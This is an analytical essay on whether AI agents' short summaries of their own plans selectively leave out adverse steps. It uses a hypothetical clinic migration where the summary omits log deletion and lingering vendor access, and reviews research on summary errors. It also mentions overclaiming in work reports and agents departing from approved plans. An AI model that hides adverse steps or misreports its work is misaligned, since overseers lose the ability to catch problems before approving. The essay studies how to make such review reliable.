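# Whether Errors in AI Document Summaries Predict Distortion in AI Summaries of Their Own Plans

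## Plan summaries and the argument that their errors are errors of choice

A plan summary is a short account of what an AI system proposes to do, which a person reads before deciding whether to allow it. These summaries matter because of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to take actions such as editing files, running commands or moving data. An agent with a long job often writes a plan first. The plan may have dozens of steps, and the person responsible for the result may have ten minutes to review it, so they read a summary of a few sentences and approve or reject the plan.

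Researchers know a good deal about how language models' summaries of other people's writing go wrong, but much less about what happens when a model summarizes its own plan. A simple argument against applying the older findings to plan summaries is partly right, but it needs more assumptions than it seems to. According to this argument, a model can misread or lose track of someone else's report, but a planner has its own plan in full, so it must have chosen to leave out anything missing from its summary.

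### Summaries of documents and summaries of one's own plan

A *document summary* summarizes a text that the summarizer did not write. A *self-summary* is a system's summary of its own plan or work. A self-summary written after the work is a *work report*, and a reader can check it against the *action log*. The software around the agent, not the agent itself, writes this log, which records the agent's tool calls (its uses of outside software). A plan summary is written before the work, when there is no log, so a reader can check it only against the full plan.

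*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of more than 5,800 agent sessions, measures omission by comparing a report with a log, and departures from the plan by comparing the plan with a log. Both comparisons need a log, so neither covers a manager who has a summary and a plan that nobody has carried out.

Agents also write self-summaries for their own use. When the working record of a job grows too long, an agent may replace the earlier part with a summary and continue from that, a step called *compaction*. Often no person reads the summary.

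Omissions and unsupported claims need separate treatment. An *omission* leaves out something the reader needed. An *unsupported claim* is a statement in a summary that the source or the action log does not support. One kind of unsupported claim, the *overclaim*, is a claim to have done work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, and it occurs mostly in work reports. A reader who doubts a claim can look it up, but nothing in the summary points to an omission. To find one, she has to guess the right question or read the source, which the summary was meant to spare her from doing.

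### Do what I mean, and check

Plan summaries are important to Seth Herd's proposal for AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match those of the people they affect. In *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*, a short post from November 2023, Herd argued that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with something like the full range of human mental abilities) could have the modest central goal of doing what a particular person means by what that person says. DWIM stands for "do what I mean", and corrigibility is, roughly, openness to human correction. With this goal, developers would not have to specify what is good for all of humanity for all time, which nobody knows how to do, and the people in charge could change their minds later.

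Herd described the checking in a reply to a commenter on that post. The system should work out what the person means, then check with them if its estimate of the consequences passes a threshold they have set or if it has conflicting readings of the request. Herd preferred this to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people value from how they behave, because that seemed to him clumsy compared with asking them. He also thought the criteria for checking before a consequential plan should not loosen very much, even after the system had learned a good deal about what its user usually intends.

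Herd's remark about summaries comes from a discussion under *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, a paper on why it is hard to design a useful agent that also reliably lets people switch it off. Herd opened the exchange on 21 February 2024 by suggesting that an agent whose goal is to follow instructions would also follow the instruction to shut down. The paper's author asked whether training an agent to follow instructions would be easy in an absolute sense. Herd answered that the "and check" part was critical. He thought it would be "pretty trivial overhead" for the system to give a short summary of its plan and get a human's approval, especially when the plan would have large effects. The attribution is secure because the same writer later refers to *Goals selected from learned knowledge* as his own post, and Herd's list of publications includes it.

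It is hard to dispute that the check takes the system little effort, since a four-sentence summary is short next to a 40-step plan. But the check also depends on what the summary includes. In his next reply, Herd gave a reason to think that instruction-following would survive a partial failure, which is that people can ask the system to shut down if they can tell in time that something has gone wrong. When the system has not yet carried out the plan, people would have to notice the problem from the summary. If the summary leaves out the alarming step, the check will not catch it.

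Herd has since become more cautious about the general approach. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (May 2025), he judged instruction-following harder than he had first thought, though also more likely to be what developers try. He added that having an AGI predict the likely outcomes of a major request before acting would not be "foolproof", and would help in proportion to how well the system predicts. That caveat concerns the quality of the prediction, but even if a system foresaw every consequence correctly, the person could still approve the plan without being told about the one that mattered.

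The burden on the reader is less trivial. Armin Ronacher (2025), a software developer, wrote that he never really used the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because in his setup it asked for approval all the time. These were requests for permission to use tools, so his case is little evidence of whether he would have minded one short summary at the end. It does show how quickly a person will bypass a check that interrupts too often. He used a far more thorough process instead, in which the agent asked him clarifying questions, he answered them in a text editor, and they went back and forth until he was reasonably happy with a written handoff document. Alignment researchers were concerned about the temptation to drop the check before agents were in common use. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry in an older reference work on alignment, includes a warning against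 skipping the user-checking phase when the system's guess about what the user meant is right 99% of the time rather than 99.999999% of the time.

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* gives developers a planning document very similar to one that has let Codex, the company's coding agent, work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. Plans on that scale are long enough that many people will want a summary. People do read plans before the work starts. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures reported by users of agents, includes one person who spent a long time on a plan because the agent kept proposing components the project did not need, such as a second email service. In the same study, departures from the expected course of a task, including departures from a plan the user had agreed to, account for 763 reports, or 11.5%. An honest summary would not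 have prevented these departures, because approving a plan settles only what the agent proposes to do, not whether it does it.

### A clinic moves its records

Suppose that a small clinic asks an agent to move its patient records from an ageing server in the back office to a new hosted system. The agent writes a plan of 40 steps and gives the practice manager this summary:

> The plan moves all patient records from the old server to the new system over one weekend. It makes two backups first and checks every copied record against the original. Staff can read records throughout and can edit them again from Monday morning. If any check fails, the clinic goes back to the old server.

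Every sentence in the summary is true of the plan. But step 17 deletes the old access logs, which show who opened which patient's file and when. The new system cannot import them and they take up space, so deleting them makes sense as part of moving the records. The clinic would need them, though, if a patient complained that someone on the staff had been reading her file. Step 31 gives the outside vendor that supplies the transfer software an account on the new system so that it can fix faults quickly. No later step closes the account, so the vendor keeps its access to patient records.

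Both steps are *adverse items*, parts of a plan that would make the reader less willing to approve it. An adverse item need not be sinister or lead the reader to reject the plan. The manager would probably have said yes on two conditions, that the agent first export the logs and that it close the vendor's account after a month. Before the weekend, meeting either condition would have added a line to the plan. Afterwards, the agent can still easily close the account, but it can no longer export the logs.

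The manager does not need most of the steps the summary omits. If each of its four sentences covers about three steps, the summary includes 12 of the 40 and omits 28, such as step 9, which renames a temporary folder. A missing step is therefore not in itself evidence of error. Whether an omission is an error depends on what this reader needs for this decision, and two sensible people could disagree about a few of the 40 steps.

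The boundary between omissions and unsupported claims can also be unclear. "Only clinic staff will have access to the new system" would be an unsupported claim, since step 31 contradicts it. "The agent removes old files after the transfer" is harder to place. In a sense it covers step 17, but it is too vague for the manager to learn from it that the clinic is about to lose its access logs, which is what she needed to know, so it is better to count the logs as omitted.

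### The argument in three premises

Why did steps 17 and 31 go missing? On one account, the answer has to be different from the answer for a document summary. Nobody appears to have published this account in full, so its wording here is a reconstruction:

1. Errors in document summaries come mainly from limited capacity. The summarizer did not read, retain or understand some of the material.
2. A planner has no such limits on its own plan.
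3. So whatever a planner's summary lacks, the planner left out by choice.

If all three hold, the known errors in document summaries are a poor guide to the errors in self-summaries. Errors of the first sort should largely disappear, and the errors worth looking for are errors of choice.

A summarizer makes a *capacity error* because it did not read, retain or understand the material. It makes a *selection error* when it omits something it had available and could have stated. If the agent had lost track of step 31 by the time it wrote the summary, omitting the vendor would be a capacity error. If it would have answered correctly when the manager asked "Does anyone outside the clinic keep access?", the omission was a selection error.

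"Choice" in the third premise means only this, and does not imply that the system considered step 31 and decided to hide it. A search engine selects ten results from millions, and no one supposes that it is concealing the eleventh. An agent's selection could come from a four-sentence limit in the clinic's software, a poor guess about what a practice manager cares about, or its training. In Communications of the ACM, Turing Award laureate Yoshua Bengio traces the human-like behavior of AI models, including deception, to training that teaches them to imitate or please people. People who write proposals tend to put the benefits first and the awkward parts in an appendix, and a model that learned to write proposals from them may well have learned to do the same, without any purpose of its own.

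*Selective omission*, a pattern of selection errors that together make the plan look better to its reader, would be worrying whether or not anything intends it. One summary is rarely enough to establish such a pattern. In the clinic's case, the summary leaves out both adverse steps, which looks suspicious, but an agent that picked its 12 steps at random from the 40 would miss both about 48% of the time (28/40 × 27/39). To distinguish selective omission from chance, one needs many summaries and a count of how often they include adverse items compared with other items that the reader needed just as much.

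The closest published work to the premises is a test of document summaries. In *How summarization loses safety signal depends on the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, each test item is an upbeat status report containing a single safety problem that is not the headline. One report reviews a successful database migration, with a line saying, in effect, that the nightly backup job still points at the retired server, so the current data has no backup. The model rates that line as urgent when it sees it alone. It then summarizes the whole report, in some runs repeatedly at shrinking lengths, and a downstream monitor is asked, in neutral terms, whether there is any risk. The post's author takes it as given that the model recognizes the problem and tests whether the problem survives the summary.

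That is nearly the distinction between a capacity error and a selection error. A model that labels a line urgent in isolation can understand it, which rules out one sort of capacity error, but the model may still have failed to notice the line halfway down a cheerful report. The test also uses documents that the model did not write. A version for self-summaries would have the agent write the migration plan, ask it directly about the risky step, and then check whether its summary mentions the step.

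The third premise follows from the second almost by definition, once "choice" means leaving out what was available, and it would hold whatever caused the errors in document summaries. The first premise matters for whether those errors predict errors in self-summaries. If it is false, and models leave out of document summaries a good deal that they have read and understood, then the habits that produce those omissions (such as a preference for headlines or for a positive tone) belong to the model. It could bring them to summaries of its own plans, so document-summary errors would predict something about self-summaries. Some of this could hold even if the first premise is true, because the premise includes the word "mainly". If four in five document errors came from limited capacity, the remaining fifth would still reflect how the model chooses what to include.

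The second premise is also a stronger claim than it looks. An agent that wrote all 40 steps of a plan may not have all of them available when it writes the summary. For example, the plan may be in a file that the agent has not reopened.

### Putting numbers on omission

A small formula shows how much depends on each part of the argument. Take an item that the reader needs. Let *a* be the chance that the item is available to the summarizer when it writes, and let *s* be the chance that the summarizer includes the item if it is available. An item gets into the summary only if both things happen, so:

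chance of omission = 1 − *a* × *s*

Because *s* is already conditional on availability, the formula does not need the two chances to be independent. Total omissions are the sum of those due to capacity, where the item was not available to the summarizer, and those due to selection, where the summarizer had the item and left it out. As shares of all items, these are 1 − *a* and *a* × (1 − *s*). The values in this table are invented for illustration.

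| Case | *a* | *s* | Lost to capacity | Lost to selection | Total omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document summary | 0.8 | 0.7 | 20% | 24% | 44% |
| Self-summary, same selection | 1 | 0.7 | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Self-summary, adverse items only | 1 | 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 70% |

In the second row, the planner has its whole plan available and selects from it exactly as it would from a document. Omissions fall from 44% to 30%. Capacity errors had accounted for 20 points, but removing them lowers the total by only 14, because the newly available items go through the same selection as the rest, which omits three in ten of them.

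In the third row, the planner still has everything available but includes adverse items only 30% of the time, so it omits far more than the document summarizer, which understands its text imperfectly. Full knowledge of the plan therefore does not guarantee a better summary. A planner with everything available does better than a document summarizer only if its *s* is greater than the product of the document summarizer's *a* and *s*, which here is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If its *s* is lower, the planner loses more through selection than it gains by knowing its own plan.

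An average can hide this. Suppose the clinic's manager needs to know ten things about the plan, of which eight are ordinary and two are the deleted logs and the vendor's account. If the planner includes ordinary items 70% of the time and adverse ones 30% of the time, it omits on average 2.4 of the eight and 1.4 of the two. That is 3.8 out of ten, or 38%, compared with the document summarizer's 44%. Self-summaries would therefore look safer on total omissions, but the manager's chance of reading about both adverse steps would be only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, if the two inclusions are independent. They probably are not, since whatever keeps one out is likely to keep out the other. For a decision about approval, the omission rate for adverse items is more useful to the manager than the rate for all items.

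The figure of 0.3 is an assumption that does not follow from the formula. Developers could also raise *s* for adverse items. Eli, in personal notes on a forum, imagines a system that explains a plan to its user and points out the consequences that, according to its model of the user, would upset the user most. This selection is as heavy as any in the table, but it favors adverse items. With *a* at 1 and *s* at 0.95 for such items, the planner would omit 5% of them, and the clinic's four-sentence summary would probably have begun with the logs. The design depends on whether developers can set *s* by instruction or training, and whether the system has a fair idea of what would upset a practice manager.

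The formula counts only missing items, so a summary that covered all ten of the manager's items and added three unsupported claims would get a perfect score. It also does not check whether the included items are correct. For example, "the vendor's access ends on Sunday" mentions step 31 but gets it wrong. A system that has its own plan in full, as the second premise assumes, can still misstate it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports that agents' own handoff notes sometimes include permissions or restrictions that the record contradicts. An unsupported claim can also make an omission harder to notice. If the summary does not mention outside access, the manager may still think to ask about it, but if it says that only clinic staff will have access, she has no reason to.

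## How far errors in document summaries come from limited capacity

If limited capacity causes most errors in document summaries, as in the first premise, errors should increase with the length of the source and mostly disappear when the source is a single page. Telling a model to be careful should also do little to reduce them, because it does not improve the model's memory. Enough studies now exist to check these expectations, at least roughly.

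A summary can go wrong even when the model has read the source correctly. In an error of generation, the model writes a sentence that the source does not support because the sentence is a plausible continuation of what it has already written. In an error of selection, the model picks the wrong parts of the source. Only errors of reading support the first premise. Few experiments separate these causes directly, so most of the evidence comes from how errors change when researchers vary the length of the source, the instructions or the model.

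### Unsupported additions

Summarizing whole novels strains a model's reading capacity the most, and early studies relied on people to check the summaries. In FABLES (2024), Yekyung Kim and colleagues asked annotators who had read the novels to mark unfaithful statements in models' summaries, and found Claude models more faithful than GPT models. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) doubted that annotators working from memory could catch errors of detail, so they automated the checking in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*.

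The study divided 16 novels, averaging about 100,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), into passages of about 4,000 tokens. Most of the novels were too recent to be in the models' training data. GPT-4o listed the key facts in each passage, from its theme down to small details, and wrote questions that the passage could answer. Each summarizing model received a whole novel and one question, and wrote a summary in response. GPT-4o then checked every sentence of the summary against the passage. Between 45% and 64% of sentences passed, depending on the model and the kind of question. Across six models, 95% of the errors were additions, information that the checker could neither find in the text nor reasonably infer from it. The other 5% distorted something in the text.

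The 95% figure probably overstates the share of additions. The checker, GPT-4o, saw only one passage of the book, so it would count a true statement from chapter 30 as an addition if the question was about chapter 3. Its verdicts matched expert labels 91.6% of the time, which suggests that it graded competently, but only against that passage.

Two other studies show how easily errors can be misclassified as additions. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, had five models summarize sets of two to ten documents on a given subtopic, and an automatic measure classed up to 45% of the content of news summaries as hallucinated. The researchers then read more than 700 of the summaries' points by hand. In the news summaries, outright fabrication made up between 0% and 9% of errors, depending on the model. Most of the rest were points that added nothing or did not belong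 to the subtopic. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), graders compared a 100-word summary with a reference text of 450 to 600 words, and often marked details as unsupported claims when the summary had left them out for lack of space. So additions seem to outnumber distortions, but by less than 19 to 1.

*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairly direct test of whether additions come from poor reading. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, write long summaries of Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and measured the share of summary sentences that the source supported. That share stayed between about 79% and 87%, with no downward trend as the texts got longer. It was 83.3% at 1,000 tokens and 86.8% at 8,000.

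Position in the summary did matter. Yang and colleagues divided each long summary into five equal parts and scored them with a stricter measure based on individual facts. For Llama, the last fifth scored 3 to 12 points below the average of the first four. To check whether summaries naturally become less faithful toward the end, they also looked at news summaries written by people. Scores for those dipped in the middle and then recovered, while Llama's kept falling. By the end of a long summary, Llama's attention (the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text when producing the next) had shifted toward its own output. Mistral 7B, which showed no consistent decline, spread its attention about evenly. A comparison between two small models is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that a summary becomes less faithful to its source as the model continues its own text.

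Yang and colleagues split a 7,000-token source into pieces, had the model summarize each piece, and then merged the results. This reduced the shortfall in the last fifth from 10.3 points to 2.0. The method shortens both what the model reads and what it writes at a time, so this result alone cannot show which change helped. Together with the flat scores across source lengths, it suggests that shortening what the model writes made the difference.

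The capacity explanation is weakest when a change in instructions reduces errors. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study, gave models reference material that covered only some parts of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover (140 of 196). Adding one sentence telling it to stay within the material reduced the rate to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 90% to 6%, although the model then also withheld answers on 7% of the parts that the material did cover. The sample was small and the task was question answering, not summarizing, but a model that stopped making unsupported claims when instructed to could evidently tell what its material did not contain.

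This default appears in summaries of hospital notes. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams and colleagues (2025) gave GPT models notes with some passages blacked out for privacy. In 15 cases the summary filled in the redacted part, once with "headache". The models had no text to misread there, and wrote what usually comes next in such a note.

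Length may still matter. The scores for whole novels are well below the 79% to 87% that Yang and colleagues found for short articles, and although the two studies measured different things, some of the gap is probably real. The safest reading is that additions are mostly generation errors, which very long sources make worse.

### Mixed-up entities and relations

Distortions are rarer, but some are alarming. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) quotes a physician who noticed that a patient's heart valve narrowing was described as severe in a cardiology note but moderate in the summary. Williams and colleagues list one summary that reported a negative examination finding as positive and another that described a former drinker as a former smoker. Of the distortions Deng and colleagues found in their summaries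 of novels, 54% got a relation wrong (what someone did, or to whom), 45% got an entity wrong (a name, a number or a pronoun), and in 1% a whole sentence contradicted the source.

This type of error best fits the first premise. The model had the text and garbled it, which looks like a failure to understand or retain. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) suggests how common this is in a neighboring task, answering scientific questions that require several linked facts. It found that in 87.3% of wrong answers, on average, the correct entity or claim had been in the text available to the model. The model had picked another entity from the same text, merged two, or answered too vaguely to name the right one. More text or a longer memory would not have helped such a model much, because it needed to keep apart things it had already read.

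Even some distortions look more like errors of generation than of misreading. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a summary that attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. According to the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one. Worsening control is the reason one would expect, so a model that writes likely sentences will tend to supply it. The clinician who caught the error called it a hallucination, although it could equally be classed as a wrong relation between two true facts. Because the line between additions and distortions is not very firm, it is hard to say what share of distortions comes from misreading. The evidence from the scientific questions suggests that most probably do, but nobody has counted for summaries.

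### Dropped qualifiers

A *qualifier* limits a claim, for example to certain patients, a dose or a period of time. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether summaries keep qualifiers. They collected 4,900 summaries by 10 models of 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They coded a conclusion as generalized if it dropped the quantity or sample from its subject ("patients benefit" for "the patients in this trial benefited"), moved from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The summaries were about twice as likely as the original abstracts to contain a generalized conclusion. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries of the same articles that medical experts had written for a journal digest.

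One of their examples is a trial of the drug dulaglutide. The original conclusion specified two weekly doses, a 26-week period, a placebo comparison and the group of young patients involved. LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model, reduced this to the claim that the drug is an "effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

An abstract has a few hundred words, so every model in the study could easily process one in full. The same model also summarized the same abstract quite differently when Peters and Chin-Yee changed the request. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. The table gives the number of additional summaries that contained one, first for a plain request and then for a request not to introduce inaccuracies.

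| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude. Across all the abstracts, it nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training may reward confident, broadly useful answers over hedged ones, and that models learn this preference. They did not test this explanation, but it would account for newer models tending to generalize more than older ones. If the errors came from weak reading, one would expect newer models to generalize less.

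Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, stopped inventing content after one added sentence, possibly because "stay within the material" is a specific instruction, while a model told to "avoid inaccuracies" can still treat a smooth general statement as accurate. The tasks and models differ too much to be sure.

The rates also need some discounting. The study counts it as a generalization when a summary says surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers and the source says "was associated", and many readers would not call that an error. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether claims were broader than the source, not whether the broader claims were justified. The dulaglutide case is plainly harmful, but the share of such cases is lower than the figures in the table.

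The models in the table are old, but *MemFail* (2026) suggests that newer systems make the same kind of error, though in a different setting. It tested systems that store short versions of what a user tells them for later use. One input is a single sentence about a character who builds clockwork automatons "only when his motivation is 8 out of 10 or higher". Some stored versions keep the subject but lose the threshold or the "only when". The source is one sentence long, so its length cannot explain the loss. A checker that looks only for unsupported statements will often miss such omissions because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out, every statement in a summary can have support in the source while a condition the reader needs is missing.

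### Omissions

Clinicians have done the most careful work on omissions, because a missing fact in a patient's record can hurt someone. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions are now the most common failure that evaluations find in AI summaries of medical records. Its leading example is a tool that Kahl and colleagues tested. In free-text comments on 147 of the tool's summaries, ten physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information 5 times.

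That ratio is partly an effect of the method, because the physicians mentioned whatever struck them. When reviewers systematically checked 100 emergency department summaries by GPT-4, they found omissions in 47% and hallucinations in 42%. *ARC* (2025) compared missing facts with wrong facts in summaries of legal opinions and scientific articles, and missing facts dominated for every model and both automatic judges. Omission seems to be the most common failure, but a ratio of nine to one is unusual.

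However, people also omit things when they summarize. In the comparison that produced the diabetes example, clinicians rated AI summaries of simulated patient records above summaries by other clinicians in 25 of 70 cases, and one reason they gave was that the AI had not left out important information.

Some omissions clearly come from limited capacity. The tool that Kahl and colleagues tested ran a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens, input and output together. Physicians complained about this limit 27 times, for instance when the tool had read just two of a patient's notes. But they also often found that a summary left out information from a note the tool had summarized. One summary did not mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes did. Kahl and colleagues coded such complaints separately from those about the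 token limit, and there were more of them.

Lin and colleagues largely avoid the problem of limited capacity. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 hospital admissions, using all the notes from each stay. Admissions in their dataset averaged about 580 sentences, far less than the model can take in at once. They trained a separate program on thousands of older summaries by clinicians to predict which sentences a clinician would have used, and used it to list the ten most likely omissions from each AI summary. Two board-certified clinicians checked the lists, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per list as clinically meaningful. Confirmation by either clinician is a lenient standard, and the program had picked the candidates because they looked like omissions. Even so, the model left out several important facts per summary despite having the full notes.

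Omissions also follow a pattern. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, an evaluation of software that writes up consultations, found that the notes, even when otherwise detailed, most often lacked psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms that patients reported. If the software were failing because conversations were too long for it, it should omit all kinds of content, perhaps more from the middle. Leaving out the patient's worries looks more like the effect of a standard for what belongs in a medical note.

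The novels allow a rough comparison between the two explanations. Deng and colleagues found that summaries answering analytical questions included 85% of the key facts at the level of theme, 50% at the level of supporting ideas and 17% at the level of detail. Models were also less likely to include details from the middle of a book than from the beginning or end, a known weakness in reading long texts. But that difference was at most about 10 points, compared with the 68-point gap between themes and details. Most of the larger gap is appropriate, since a summary shouldn't include every detail, but it makes ordinary selection easy to mistake for poor reading.

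Longer sources make omissions worse, but for more than one reason. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared recent models with human writers on scientific articles. The human summaries were rated more informative, by 0.18 points on the shortest third of the articles and 0.54 points on the longest third, which supports the first premise. Belem and colleagues also found that models recovered a smaller share of the relevant points as the number of documents rose from two to ten. But the drop tracked the ratio of points the models wrote to points there were to find, so the models were not writing enough when there was more to report.

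Training can also shift the balance between including key facts and making only supported statements. Deng and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained to reason through problems. The reasoning version included 7 percentage points fewer of the key facts, but the share of its sentences that the passage supported was 13 points higher. The two models are the same size, so the training changed how the model used what it read.

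Even if these are selection errors, there is only weak evidence that they flatter the subject of a document summary. *Faithful by Design* (2026) had one annotator score 51 summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average score for selective reporting was 2.71 out of 3, where 3 means fully faithful. The paper attributes the shortfall to a tendency to present results favorably. That may be right, but the score is close to the maximum, so the tendency would be slight, and only one annotator did the scoring.

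### Asking about the omitted item

A more direct way to separate capacity errors from selection errors is to ask the model about the item it left out, as the clinic's manager could have asked about outside access. For the kidney patient, a tester would give the tool the same notes and ask whether doctors were considering a transplant. The answers estimate *a* in the omission formula for the omitted items.

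The full check has four steps:

1. List the items in the source that the reader needs, before seeing the summary.
2. Have the model write the summary, and mark which items are missing.
3. Ask the same model about each missing item, giving it the same source.
4. Count correct answers as selection errors and wrong ones as capacity errors.

Recent work provides methods for most of the diagnostic's steps. For the second step, *LongSumEval* (2026) has a model write questions about a document's main content, then try to answer them from the summary alone. The share it can answer is the summary's coverage, and the questions it cannot answer are the omissions. It matters that omissions are checked one at a time. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI clinical notes, found that models asked to judge a note mostly overlook what is missing from it, but do much better when they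 have to give a verdict on each fact in turn. This result is itself a small example of the diagnostic, because the models could check for a fact but did not do so unprompted.

No published study seems to have run the third step on summaries with the summarizer answering. The LessWrong test of safety warnings in status reports comes close, but it asks the model about the warning in isolation, not in the report. The nearest study with a broad design, *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), had 13 models summarize the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and tracked which questions about the documents could still be answered from each summary. One collection consisted of 200 abstracts of medical trials, averaging 290 words.

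The design also allows a version of the diagnostic that needs no question, because it compares a model's summaries at different lengths. If a model's 200-word summary reports whether the result was statistically significant and its 50-word summary does not, the model had the fact and ranked it below others. The researchers confirmed that the models' longer summaries largely extend their shorter ones. On the trial abstracts, GPT-4o's 200-word summaries contained 81% of the content that answered the questions, and Llama's contained 71%. Study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. The models ranked content consistently across repeated runs, and larger and newer models agreed more with one another.

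A short summary has to leave things out, so omissions are errors only if the model ranks information differently from its reader, which it often does. Eighteen experts rated how important each question a summary might answer was, and their ratings correlated only weakly with what the models included. More surprisingly, the models' own ratings, given when asked directly, also correlated only weakly with what they included. A user therefore cannot find out what a model will drop by asking it what it considers important, and has to ask about the facts themselves.

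A correct answer in the third step is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the question is also a hint. A model that missed the transplant when summarizing may find it when asked about transplants. The omission counts as a selection error under the definition used here, because the model could have stated the fact, but a defender of the first premise could fairly object that failing to notice something is a limit on reading. An open question, such as what the notes contain about the patient's kidneys, gives a weaker hint. Comparing summaries of different lengths gives no hint, which is the main reason to prefer that method where it applies.

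The other reason is that models can be right by accident. *SCOP* (2025) tested whether models that answer a question about a text correctly can also identify the sentences that support the answer. Often they could not, and for GPT-4o this mismatch was more than seven times as common on questions that required inference as on those that only required finding a fact. If a summary leaves out a patient's age and the model then guesses it correctly from her diagnosis, the check will record a capacity error as a selection error. Changing the fact in the source and seeing whether the answer changes too could catch this. COVERAGE-TRACE does something similar to test whether a summary depends on a given fact.

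### Current models, and what remains of the premise

For the strongest current models, the third step should mostly indicate selection. *VELD-QA* (October 2026) tested nine models on questions about long documents. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did better with the whole document than with the three pages that a search tool judged most relevant. Five weaker models did worse with the whole document, by 3 to 13 points. The best whole-document results were 2.3 to 4.8 points below what the models scored when given exactly the right pages. This small gap is the loss from having to find the passage. It is a lower bound on reading failures because it leaves out questions that the models got wrong even with the right pages. The frontier models' advantage over the search tool shrank on documents of more than 100 pages.

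A frontier model can usually answer a direct question about a document of ordinary length, yet summaries of sources of modest length still omit things their readers wanted. These findings come from different models and tasks, and it would be useful to measure both on the same documents. Unless frontier models omit very little, which nobody has shown, most of their omissions must be errors in selecting what to include. One remedy is to tell the model what matters. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* does this for hospital charts by replacing the open request for a summary with a fixed list of questions about heart failure. In a pilot, physicians using the results often finished their reviews faster without losing accuracy.

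The first premise, that document errors come mainly from limited capacity, was plausible for a tool with room for two clinical notes, but it is probably false for current models when sources fit comfortably in their context window. Additions come mostly from generation, and a single well-chosen instruction can reduce them. Models drop qualifiers even when summarizing one-page abstracts or single sentences. Omissions are the largest group of errors, and they also have the strongest evidence that the cause is how models select what to include. Misreading probably still explains most mixed-up entities and relations, and some of the omissions from very long documents.

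Models sometimes omit a fact that they would have found if asked but did not notice by themselves. If that counts as limited capacity, then limited capacity explains a good part of the omissions. But this limit remains even when a model has its whole source in view, and that full view was the reason for expecting a model that summarizes its own plan to be free of it. Either way, document summaries contain many errors that knowing the full text would not have prevented, and these errors are evidence of how a model chooses and phrases things whatever it is summarizing. Researchers have collected little of this evidence. For *Dont ignore omissions!*, Ehud Reiter, a researcher in language generation, searched the papers of ACL 2025, a leading conference in the field, and found 96 that mentioned hallucination and none that mentioned omission.

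## Whether a planner can report everything in its own plan

Even if most omissions from document summaries come from selection, a planner could still have an advantage over other summarizers if, as the second premise assumes, it knows its own plan completely. Whether it does depends on what it means for a system to know a plan. It could mean any of these:

- The system *has the text*. The whole plan is in its context window, the text that a model can take in at one time.
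- The system *can answer*. It responds correctly to questions about any part of the plan.
- The system *can explain*. It can state why each step is in the plan and what it expects to happen.

An agent can have its whole plan in its context window and still misreport it. Suppose that all 40 steps of the clinic's plan are there, and the practice manager asks whether anyone outside the clinic will keep access to the records. The right answer is yes, because no step closes the vendor's account, but the agent has to notice that this step is missing. It could easily reply that the vendor has access only for the transfer weekend, since such accounts often work that way. A crowded context window makes mistakes like this more likely. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), a model compressing a 96,000-token history attends poorly to the whole of it and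 writes short, inconsistent summaries.

Now suppose the agent answers correctly, and the manager asks why the plan deletes the access logs. The agent replies that the new system cannot import them and that they take up space. Both facts are true, but step 17 may be in the plan because the migration guides in the model's training data tend to end with clearing out the old server. The agent may never have considered exporting the logs. The manager would wrongly believe that the agent had considered it and rejected the idea.

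An agent can also explain a plan without having its text. Before it reopens the plan file, it may be able to say why it scheduled the move for a weekend, but not that step 17 deletes something.

### What expert surgeons leave out

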